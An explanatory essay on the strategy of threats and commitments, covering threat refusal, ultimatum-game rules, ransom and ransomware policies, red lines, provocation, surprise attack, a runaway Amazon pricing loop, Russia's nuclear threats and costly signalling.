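An agent can reliably refuse threats without a new decision theory. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, notes that a causal agent can commit itself in advance. Schwarz suggests giving it different desires. Suppose a victim would lose 4 by conceding and 10 by being punished. If its pride leads it to value defiance at more than 6, it will prefer to refuse, and anyone who knows this will leave it alone. However, the same pride would make it a more dangerous threatener, since it would lose less by punishing those who defied it.

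### Threats and hard bargains

A policy of refusing threats must define what counts as a threat. Readers of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* raised the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. An owner who treats this as a threat and refuses to pay will lose the house. In Schelling's terms, the bank has given a warning rather than a threat, because if the payments stop, it would rather take the house than get nothing.

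In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong models extortion as a short game. One player can make a threat or leave things as they are. If threatened, the other can surrender or resist, and the first can then carry out the threat or drop it. The game counts as extortion only if surrendering leaves the victim worse off than being left alone, and carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than either dropping it or never making it. Both conditions refer to a default, the outcome without the threat. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he treats the default as almost the only difference between extortion and hard bargaining over a trade. An extorter threatens to hurt the other party unless he gets what he wants, while a hard bargainer threatens to refuse a deal that would have helped them both.

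Philosophers disagree about how to set the baseline. Robert Nozick counted a proposal as a threat if it made the consequences of an action worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, explains Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, yet has only made a poorer offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. Choosing case by case may be good enough for a court, which can hear arguments about the baseline after the event, but an agent that publishes a rule against giving in to threats has to choose beforehand.

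One workable test for telling extortion from trade is which reputation would help the target more. A target of extortion benefits from being known to refuse, while a customer benefits from being known to pay. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an online discussion, describes a man who offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. The parent gains by being known to refuse if the man would save the child anyway, but by being known to pay if he would otherwise walk past. Applying the test therefore requires knowing what the man would do without payment, which he has good reason to misrepresent.

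The discussion's other example is a firefighters' strike in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. The union treats fair pay as the default, while the city treats normal service as the default. If both sides have a firm rule against giving in to threats, each can follow its rule and the strike will go on.

### Refusing some of the time

Refusal can be partial. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. A causal agent accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who thinks $5 is fair could reject anything lower, which removes the reason to offer less. But if the proposer thinks $4.99 is fair and offers that, both get nothing because they disagree by one cent.

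*Ultimatum game*, a page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a compromise that Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested. The responder accepts a low offer just rarely enough that the proposer would have done better to offer $5. A proposer who offers x keeps 10 − x if the responder accepts, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − x). If the responder accepts a $4 offer with a probability of 83%, slightly below 5/6, the proposer expects $4.98, a little less than the $5 from a fair offer, and the responder still gets $4 most of the time.

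The table compares this rule with the behaviour of human responders, using acceptance rates from the same page.

| Offer | Rule accepts just under | Responder then expects just under | People accept | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always accepts) | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
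| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish very low offers more harshly than the rule requires, and a proposer facing them does best by offering half. Those who score highly on a test of reflective thinking are more forgiving of slightly low offers, accepting $4 in 92% of cases and $5 in 99%. A proposer facing them can therefore expect to earn more by offering $4 ($5.52) than by offering $5 ($4.95). People also accept $2 far more often when they know that the experimenter has barred the proposer from offering more, which suggests that they are responding to the proposer's choice and not only to the size of their share.

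Samin extends the method to threats in general. In the threat at the start of this section, the victim can concede just under 3/7 of the time without making the threat profitable. If someone makes the threat anyway, the victim loses about 7.4 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by always refusing. In the Chicken game at the bridge, if Column is bound to press, Row can yield slightly less than 8/9 of the time. Column then averages just under the 2 it would get if both yielded, so it gains nothing from being bound. Row averages about 0.2, which is much better than a guaranteed collision but worse than the 1 it would get by always yielding.

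The victim must know the threatener's payoffs to set these probabilities, and Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about them not to give in at all. Repeated offers are also a problem. A proposer could offer $1, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, and then offer $5 if that fails, for an average of about $7.20. The responder could refuse to hear any second offer, but one reader of Samin's post objected that the other side sometimes has an honest reason to make a better one.

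A careful policy protects a responder only if proposers can tell that responder apart from more lenient ones. *Ultimatum game* describes a responder who accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, so a proposer expects $4.90 from making one. If the proposer cannot tell responders apart and more than one in 14 accepts such offers 90% of the time, offering everyone $3 earns more on average than the $5 from an even split.

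Even a perfectly legible rule works only on proposers who take it into account. DiGiovanni argues that this is the weak point in the approach. The responder does not adjust its policy to the proposer's, because that would invite exploitation, and the proposer may decide not to adjust for the same reason. A proposer who expects most people to yield to fixed demands may commit to a high one without checking whom it faces. Updatelessness does not help, since two updateless agents who each ignore the other's demand are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. The Arbital page says that nobody has derived Yudkowsky's solution from a formal theory.

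### Ransom policies in practice

Governments have long disagreed about paying kidnappers, so their record offers a rough test of the claim that concessions invite threats. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model to detect changes in the rate of kidnapping. From 2001 to 2013, terrorists' successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

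The direction of the effect fits the threatener's calculation, but its size is less certain because governments do not make concessions at random. A terrorist group that is growing stronger may win more negotiations and also take more hostages, whether or not winning negotiations leads it to take them.

It is harder to show that refusing keeps a country's citizens safe. The United States refuses concessions, yet 84 of its citizens were kidnapped in the years after 2001, more than from any other country. Other research has found little evidence that the policy deters kidnappers. Kidnappers of Americans often made their demands to another government, which the policy did not bind. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2015 opinion piece in favour of paying, argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda, and ask for money later as a "Plan B". The kidnappers of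 the American journalist James Foley, whom Islamic State murdered in 2014, reportedly asked for 100 million euros, a figure so high that they may not have cared much about being paid.

These findings are compatible. If killing a hostage brings a group publicity that it values, the group has a motive to kidnap even when it expects no ransom, and the prospect of a ransom can add to that motive. A country that refuses to pay may therefore have many victims, but fewer than if it paid. Comparing countries' totals cannot show whether refusal reduces kidnapping, because hostages of some nationalities have more propaganda value to kidnappers.

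Ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them, are closer to the pure case because most of them want money. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to bar public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying, and to make other businesses report any intention to pay. The argument for a ban is that a law makes a hospital's refusal more believable than its own promise would, since a hospital with locked records has strong reasons to pay despite having promised not to.

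A ransomware gang loses almost nothing by carrying out its threat, because it only has to leave the files locked. Its main cost is breaking in. If an attack costs 1 to mount and a ransom brings 20, attacks are profitable as long as more than one victim in 20 pays. A ban on paying ransoms that cut the share of payers from 40% to 10% would take away most of the gangs' income but still leave attacks profitable. Some gangs also break in wherever they can and learn only afterwards whose network it is, so they cannot avoid hospitals in response to the ban. A hospital that obeys the ban then has to rebuild its systems without the decryption key.

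## Known thresholds and fixed retaliation rules

A ban on paying ransoms fixes in advance how a victim will answer a demand. States and alliances also publish rules about how they will answer an attack. These rules usually name a threshold, or red line, the level of provocation at which a stated response is due. Rivals who read such a rule learn what to avoid, but also how much they can do without provoking a response, and anyone who wants the response learns how to set it off.

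### Steps too small to punish

Suppose a defender holds territory worth 10 and announces that it will punish any rival who seizes 1 or more in a single step. A rival who seizes 0.9 at a time never reaches the threshold and has taken 9.9 after eleven steps.

The defender could keep a running total of its losses and punish whichever step brings the total to 1. The rival would then stop at 0.9 if it believed the threat. But it may doubt that the defender would respond to another 0.1 with a punishment meant for much larger losses. The two sides may also disagree about when the count began.

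Another answer is to leave the punishment to chance. Suppose the punishment lowers the rival's payoff by 15, and the defender imposes it with a probability equal to one-tenth of the size of the rival's step.

| Size of step (the rival's gain) | Chance of punishment | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1.35 |
| 5 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 15 |

The expected loss is 1.5 times the gain whatever the size of the step, so smaller steps don't help the rival. If it tries the eleven steps of 0.9 anyway, the defender has about a 65% chance of punishing at least one.

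When a punishment cannot be made smaller, a state can still threaten a small probability of it. For example, it can run a one-in-a-hundred risk of nuclear war. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He applied similar reasoning to trip wires, which are small forces stationed where an invader would have to attack them. He points out that the other side may assign any probability to a trip wire working, although people usually assume that it simply expects the trip wire to work or to fail.

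A random rule is hard to make believable, though. When the draw comes out as "do not punish", a sincere defender looks the same as one who was bluffing, and after eleven steps of 0.9 there is still a 35% chance that a sincere defender has not punished anything. The defender must also be willing to risk a disaster over a step of 0.1.

The political scientist Dan Altman describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger who tries to gain by fait accompli and a defender who sets red lines to prevent it. In a fait accompli, the challenger takes something and leaves the defender to accept the loss or fight. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted grey areas, either islands that lie awkwardly between two countries or places where the border is unclear. From 1918 to 2016, states seized territory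 by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 public threats led another state to hand territory over, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* Both numbers count only successes, so they do not show which method is more likely to work.

Altman's newer data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which summarises his book on the subject, reports that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued, and that challengers now more often take a small area first and then try to avoid a war. Miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945, so a challenger who thinks it has stayed below a threshold can be badly wrong.

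This pattern depends on both sides being reluctant to shoot first. *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a South Asian Voices review of Altman's work, argues that his account does not explain conflicts between India and Pakistan because neither country hesitates to use force when it sees an opportunity.

The choice of line also determines what a challenger can do below it. Altman and Miller examine this for states that try to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. They could threaten to respond when a country enriches uranium, when it builds a weapon or when it tests one, and each choice has weaknesses that the country can exploit. If the line is at building a weapon, for instance, a government can stockpile enriched uranium and stop just short of assembly. A line at enrichment would catch it earlier, but a state that drew one would have to be ready to punish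 a country that might only want fuel for power stations. (AI developers face a similar choice when they publish capability thresholds for their models.)

### Outside the stated line

In a speech on 12 January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines but left out South Korea and Taiwan. Less than six months later, North Korea invaded the South. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, recounts that critics immediately pointed to the speech. Dwight Eisenhower, campaigning for president in 1952, charged that the omission "gave the green light" to the invasion (University of Pittsburgh, *Korea*, 2000).

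Documents from the Soviet archives give this charge some support. North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, had been asking Stalin since 1948 to approve an attack, but Stalin had refused because he assumed the United States would respond with force. On 30 January 1950, 18 days after the speech, Stalin gave his general approval. The Hoover Institution account of this sequence treats it as evidence that the speech encouraged the war.

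But Stalin may have decided earlier. A historian who spoke to American RadioWorks argues that Stalin changed his mind at the very beginning of January, probably because he had learned of NSC 48, a secret American policy paper on Asia. Acheson called the charge specious because his perimeter had also left out Australia and New Zealand.

Both accounts treat Stalin's expectations of the United States as important to his decision, but they disagree about whether he formed them from the speech or from a secret document. If it was the document, a vaguer speech would have made no difference, because Stalin already knew the policy behind it. Either way, he was misled, because the United States sent troops to defend South Korea within days of the invasion. Its stated line was narrower than the policy it followed. An earlier promise to fight for South Korea might have prevented the war if Stalin had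 believed it.

A list of what a state will defend is therefore risky even if everything on it is accurate, because rivals will draw conclusions about whatever is missing. Acheson had tried to limit such conclusions by saying that, although nobody could guarantee areas outside the perimeter against attack, a country there could look to the United Nations for help if it resisted. That was close to what happened in Korea, but this qualification was much less memorable than the perimeter itself.

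### Provocation by third parties

A third party that neither rival controls can also exploit a fixed retaliation rule. Suppose a militia would gain 5 from a war between two neighbouring states and lose 1 by staging an attack on their border. If one state always retaliates against the other after an attack, the militia makes a net gain of 4. If that state investigates first and retaliates only one time in ten, the militia expects to lose 0.5 and has no reason to attack.

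*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) analyses a game in which two players, each unsure how hostile the other is, choose to be hawkish or dovish after an extremist sends a public message, which can be a provocative act. The message's effect depends on how each player wants to respond to the other. If each is more inclined to be hawkish when the other is likely to be, their actions are "strategic complements". A hawkish extremist can then make both players more aggressive, which makes conflict more likely and leaves them worse off.

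In Chicken, by contrast, each driver wants to yield if the other presses. When actions are "strategic substitutes" like these, a dovish extremist can manipulate the players by making one side more dovish and the other more hawkish, but a hawkish extremist cannot manipulate them.

This result points to a weakness in the rule of copying Column, which served Row well at the bridge. A driver who adopts that rule answers pressing with pressing, as if the game were one of complements. This is useful against a lone rival who can read the rule, but anyone who can make Column appear to press can exploit it.

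In Chicago in 1919, Black and Irish-American residents suspected each other of preparing for violence, and some were arming themselves in response. Extremist Irish-American "athletic clubs" then deliberately provoked the riots that many on both sides had feared. Baliga, in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, adds that provocateurs hope to draw an enemy into a larger fight that will eventually force it out, and do not expect it to withdraw after one small attack.

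Retaliation can also hit the wrong party, especially after a cyberattack, whose source is often hard to trace. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers facing one defender, who wants to punish only the guilty but has imperfect evidence of who attacked. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less risk of retaliation.

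For example, suppose that states A and B each attack in one month out of ten, and that the evidence never shows which of them was responsible. After an attack, the probability is 50% for each. If A starts attacking in four months out of ten, the probability that any given attack came from A rises to 80%, and the probability for B falls to 20%. A defender who always retaliates against the likelier suspect will now never punish B. Wolitzky applies this to the United States in MIT News, arguing that if its first instinct after every cyberattack is to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

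Always blaming A also gives A less reason to hold back. Retaliation deters A only to the extent that attacking raises A's chance of being punished, and punishing A for B's attacks makes that increase smaller. Slides on the paper, published by the American research company NSI (2019), therefore advise concentrating retaliation on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, even if others are more aggressive.

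According to the same slides, better technology for tracing attacks will not always improve deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates only if it is at least 60% sure who attacked, and that after every attack its evidence gives a 65% probability that A is guilty, with the rest spread over several other states. It then retaliates against A every time. A new system divides the attacks into two equal groups, with a 90% probability that A is guilty in one and 40% in the other. The better-informed defender rightly stops retaliating in the second group. But about three in ten of A's own attacks fall into that group and now go unpunished, so A is deterred less than before.

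Baliga and colleagues find that a defender improves deterrence if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, since it then doesn't have to stick to the 60% rule. They also find that the best commitment does not always mean retaliating more after every kind of evidence. A simple published rule such as "we will answer every attack" is therefore unlikely to be the best one when it is unclear who attacked.

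### Striking first against a rival that strikes on warning

A rule of retaliating at the first sign of an attack is meant to deter surprise attacks, but it can also give a frightened rival a reason to make one. Suppose that two states in a crisis each lose nothing if neither strikes. A state that strikes first loses 2 and its victim loses 10, and if both strike together each loses 6. If the rival will strike with probability p, then a state expects to lose

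- by waiting: 10p
- by striking: 2(1 − p) + 6p = 2 + 4p

Striking is better than waiting if p, the chance that the rival will strike, is greater than 1/3. In ordinary times p is tiny, and both states wait. Suppose the rival strikes whenever its warning system reports an attack, and one state has started to move its bombers to safer airfields. If there is a 40% chance that the rival's system will mistake this move for an attack, the state expects to lose 4 by waiting and 3.6 by striking. It did not want war and moved the bombers only to protect them, but knowing the rival's rule gives it a reason to strike first.

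*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether fears of attack could build on each other in a "multiplier" effect, even between two rational players who understood what was happening. The settings of warning systems can produce this effect. A system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing the first error usually increases the second. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms, which gives its rival more to fear.

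Suppose each of two states would strike by mistake in 2% of crises if it had no fear of the other's mistakes. Fear makes each state add half of the risk it sees in the other to its own 2%. Each state's risk then rises to 3%, then 3.5%, and eventually settles at 4%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, it settles at 20%, and if each adds all of it, the risk keeps growing until a strike is certain.

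*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes a game in which each player almost certainly prefers that neither side acquire new weapons, but wants them if the other side is likely to get them. Even a small chance that one player is hostile and will arm in any case can make an arms race certain. A few nervous players arm because of that chance, which gives slightly less nervous players a reason to arm, and so on.

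Changing the rule alone may not reduce the danger, because a state whose weapons would be destroyed in a first strike has good reason to launch them early. In his 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for forces that could survive an attack, so that a state would not have to launch them when "the lights start flashing". In the example above, suppose better-protected forces reduce the loss of being struck first from 10 to 7. Striking is then better only if p is above 2/3, and a 40% chance of a misunderstanding no longer justifies it.

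### Two pricing programs on Amazon

In 2011 two booksellers using fixed pricing rules accidentally drove each other's prices into the millions. The biologist Michael Eisen wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook available second-hand from $35.54. As Eisen (2011) describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. He watched the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

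Each rule made sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. The second probably did not own the book, Eisen guessed, and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered one, so it needed a margin. But in each daily round, the two rules together multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price grew by about 27% a day, doubling in less than three days. Ten rounds multiply it by about 10.8, which takes $2,198,177.95 to roughly $23.7 million. At the same rate, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, Eisen reports, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much.

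No one had to buy the book, so the mistake cost almost nothing. A ceiling in either seller's rule would have stopped the prices from rising, but neither seller seems to have considered one. The same arithmetic would apply if the numbers measured the damage two states did to each other. A state that always replied with slightly less force than it had suffered might consider its policy restrained, but if its rival always replied with 27% more, the conflict would still grow by nearly 27% a round. If the rival didn't change its rule, the first state would have to reply with less than about 79% of the force it had suffered to stop the growth.

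### Clear and ambiguous thresholds

A defender worried about small steps might prefer to keep its threshold secret. In the earlier example, the territory is worth 10 and the punishment inflicts a loss of 15 on the rival. If the rival thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, a first step of 1 has a 10% chance of triggering the punishment, the same as under the random rule.

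What happens next depends on whether the secret threshold applies to single steps or to the running total. If it applies to single steps, a rival that has taken 1 without punishment knows that it can safely take 1 again. The first step carried an expected loss of 1.5, but nine times in ten the rival can then take the other 9 safely, one unit at a time. A first step of 0.1 is even less risky. If the threshold applies to the running total, each unpunished step brings the rival closer to it. The chance that the next unit triggers punishment is 10% at the start, 20% after 5 units and 50% after 8. A rival that has met no resistance may not know which kind of threshold it faces, and therefore whether another step of the same size is safe or riskier than the last.

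Secrecy can also cause wars that nobody wants. Suppose the defender will retaliate if it loses 5 of 10 units of territory, but the rival believes the threshold is 8. The rival may take 6 and provoke retaliation that hurts both sides. If the defender had published the threshold, the rival would have stopped just short of 5, and the defender would have lost up to half of the territory but avoided the war. The case for publishing the threshold is strongest when a war would be terrible for both sides and the defender can set the threshold close to the territory it already holds, as the United States might have done in Korea.

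In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) accept that an adversary can ignore a red line, but argue against abandoning red lines altogether. Altman's remedy for faits accomplis relies more on deployments than on statements. In slides from NSI (2018), he calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and says that trip wires are often the best tool, with West Berlin as a precedent. Although the Western garrison there could not have held the city, an invader would have had to kill American, British and French soldiers to take it. He adds that placing a trip wire can itself be a provocation.

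Some states are deliberately vague about what weapons they have, as distinct from when they would use them. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, though most people believe it does and the standard logic of deterrence suggests that a state with powerful weapons should show them. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) consider a small power that can refuse arms inspections by a big one. They find that ambiguity reduces proliferation by acting as a substitute for weapons, because a small power that others already suspect of being armed has less reason to pay for weapons. But hiding the truth can lead to harmful mistakes, and ambiguity does not always protect the small power from attack. Iraq, one of the cases behind the paper, had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded it in 2003 to remove them.

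A threat can also be clear about what is forbidden but vague about the response. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, but each ally decides for itself what action is necessary. A rival therefore cannot calculate exactly how the allies would respond to an attack.

President Barack Obama's warning to Syria was vague about both the threshold and the response. In August 2012 he said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculations. By June 2013, his administration had concluded that Syrian forces had used such weapons several times on a small scale, but it did not attack. In August 2013, a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to authorise a military strike, but before it voted, Russia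 proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed.

Critics often cite this as the classic empty threat. The small attacks look like steps taken below an unclear threshold, and Syria used chemical weapons again in later years. Yet the prospect of a strike helped persuade Syria to surrender a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, which bombing could not have destroyed safely. Because Obama had not promised a particular response, he could accept this offer without breaking his word. A fixed rule of bombing after any chemical attack would have been more credible but would have made the bargain harder to reach.

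### Russia's red lines since 2022

Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and December 2024, according to Perkovich (2026). Some Russian warnings named a specific threshold. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* covers one such explicit threat from September 2022, when Russia said that the United States would cross a "red line" if it sent Ukraine longer-range missiles. The United States later sent them, and Ukraine fired some into Russia.

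Moscow also warned against attacks on Russian cities, the bridge to Crimea and the regions it had annexed. The Moscow Times (2023) judged that by August 2023 Moscow had made so many threats that it could no longer briefly state its red lines or how it would respond, and that Ukraine had become bolder as a result.

Western governments approached these lines gradually, sending portable air-defence weapons within a month and then artillery that could hit targets far behind the front. *The Paradoxes of Escalation in Ukraine* notes that Russia tolerated many of these increases, perhaps because each still fell short of the war's most important limits. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes the American strategy as "learning by doing", in which Washington tried over the course of the war to reduce the uncertainty that President Putin used to deter NATO from helping Ukraine. Western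 governments were acting like the rival who tests a secret threshold with a small first step.

The threats still had some use for Russia. Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, writes that the early ones led Western governments to hold back, and that critics later blamed them for delaying vital military aid. Umland and Budjeryn, writing in Nowa Europa Wschodnia in November 2026, argue that Ukraine keeps crossing Russia's red lines while fear of nuclear escalation still limits what the West supplies. Counting the red lines crossed without punishment therefore misses the weapons that arrived late or never arrived.

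Russia also had a published nuclear doctrine, which weakened its nuclear threats. The version adopted in 2014 allowed it to use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack, or to conventional aggression "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes how Russian officials cited these conditions to deny any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine after other governments condemned Russia's nuclear rhetoric in 2022. Russia could end the war by withdrawing its troops, so it was hard to present the war as a threat to its existence. That autumn it annexed four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend them by all available means, but few countries recognised the annexation, so losing the regions did not clearly meet the condition either.

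In November 2024, Russia lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Podvig doubts that this change did much to justify using them to defend land that most countries do not regard as Russian. His account is a good argument for publishing thresholds, since other states could judge Russia's threats against its own published doctrine. It is less clear how much the doctrine restrained Russia. Podvig says that nobody knows for certain whether its leaders considered using nuclear weapons in 2022, and they had other reasons not to, including public opposition from China and India.

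Ukraine and its allies have already crossed Russian red lines, and President Zelensky and some Western commentators have inferred that the West can do almost anything without risking escalation. Defense Priorities disputes this. The inference would be sound if Russia judged each act alone, because acts that drew no response could then be repeated. But if Russia responds to its total losses, the earlier crossings may have brought it closer to retaliating. Stulberg's July 2026 assessment fits the second case. He argues that Russia's setbacks and Ukraine's strikes deep inside the country, some of them on nuclear-capable bombers, have made Moscow's threats more credible and increased the risk of escalation.

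The Russian analyst Oleg Yanovsky denies that Russian deterrence is in crisis. In *Красные линии и новые угрозы*, published in Актуальные комментарии on 3 December 2026, he writes that deterrence would be in crisis if NATO believed Moscow would hold back its nuclear weapons even under the gravest threat, but that Ukraine's strikes are not evidence that NATO believes this.

*Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in November 2026 that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He added that Russia weighs all the factors, including whether retaliation would be proportionate to the damage it has suffered. Medvedev often makes such threats and has little direct power. But if his description is accurate, passing the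 published threshold only allows Russia's leaders to consider using nuclear weapons, and a rival cannot learn from the doctrine at what point they would decide to do so.

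## How commitment devices work and what makes them believed

Russia's leaders remain free to do nothing when a rival crosses one of their red lines, and rivals know this. A commitment device takes away part of that freedom. Some devices remove an option, as when an army burns the bridge it would need for a retreat. Others leave every option open but change the consequences of choosing it, or hand the choice to somebody else. The political scientist Reiter lists several devices that Schelling and others described, including alliance treaties, small forces stationed abroad and "giving mad leaders or computers the ability to start wars".

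### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat believable. One is to tie hands, by creating a penalty that applies only if a rival issues a challenge and the leader then backs down. The other is to sink costs, by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, whatever happens later.

Suppose a leader holds territory that a rival may challenge. A war would lower the leader's payoff by 3, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Surrendering the territory would give the leader 0. A determined leader, who values the territory at 10, expects 2 from fighting and would fight. A reluctant leader, who values it at 4, expects −1 and would surrender. The rival cannot tell which type of leader it faces. In each cell below, the first number is the determined leader's payoff and the second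 is the reluctant leader's.

| | Rival stays away | Rival challenges, leader fights | Rival challenges, leader backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No signal** | 10, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ties hands (penalty of 2)** | 10, 4 | 2, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **Sinks a cost of 5** | 5, −1 | −3, −6 | −5, −5 |

Tying hands makes the reluctant leader willing to fight, because backing down now has a payoff of −2 and fighting has a payoff of −1. The penalty does not apply if the rival stays away.

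Sinking a cost lowers every payoff by 5, so the reluctant leader would still back down if challenged. Mobilising works only as evidence of the leader's resolve. Even if it were certain to keep the rival away, the reluctant leader would end up with −1, which is worse than surrendering for 0. The determined leader would end up with 5, which is better than fighting for 2. A rival who sees the troops mobilise can therefore infer that the leader is determined.

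In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. In the example, suppose one rival in five will challenge even a leader who is sure to fight, and the rest stay away. A reluctant leader who ties hands then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 and fights a war one time in five. If sinking costs were the only signal available, the same leader would send no signal, surrender for a payoff of 0 and fight no wars. Fearon added that real leaders do sometimes bluff, which his model does not explain.

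Few real signals belong to only one type. Mobilisation costs money immediately, but it also improves the chance of winning, and a leader who then sends the troops home may look weak. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more types. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, fall due later whatever the state does. Quek puts that upkeep at about $260 million a year for 20 warheads. A state pays reducible costs now but can offset them if it carries out the threat. Similarly, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more convincing with packed bags, because they would have to pack anyway if they left.

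During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps reduced the harm a war would do to the United States, though neither made an American victory more likely. The hospital report reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he decided to propose a settlement.

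Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
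| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it by fighting. In the other rows it did no better than a free threat, and the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 for instalment costs could be due to chance. Perhaps a small payment suggests that the state would not make a full one. Comparing rows is also risky, because the free threat is the same in every row, yet its score ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording itself probably affected the ratings.

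People may also fail to infer resolve from a costly signal. In an earlier experiment played for money, Quek found that players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave in just as often without the signal as with it.

### Whether audiences punish leaders who back down

A leader who makes a public threat puts their reputation at risk. The political damage from then backing down is called an audience cost, and risking it is the best-known way of tying hands. When Fearon introduced the idea in 1994, one of his examples was President Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba.

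Researchers usually test for audience costs by describing an imaginary crisis to members of the public. Some read that their leader stayed out of it, and others read that the leader made a threat and then backed down. Many such experiments have found lower approval after the empty threat. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

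It is less clear that audiences enforce promises of restraint. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues concluded that the public also punishes a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, which found a penalty for abandoning a threat but none for abandoning a promise to stay out. If the later result is right, the prospect of public punishment can make a leader's threat believable, but not the promise of restraint that usually has to go with it.

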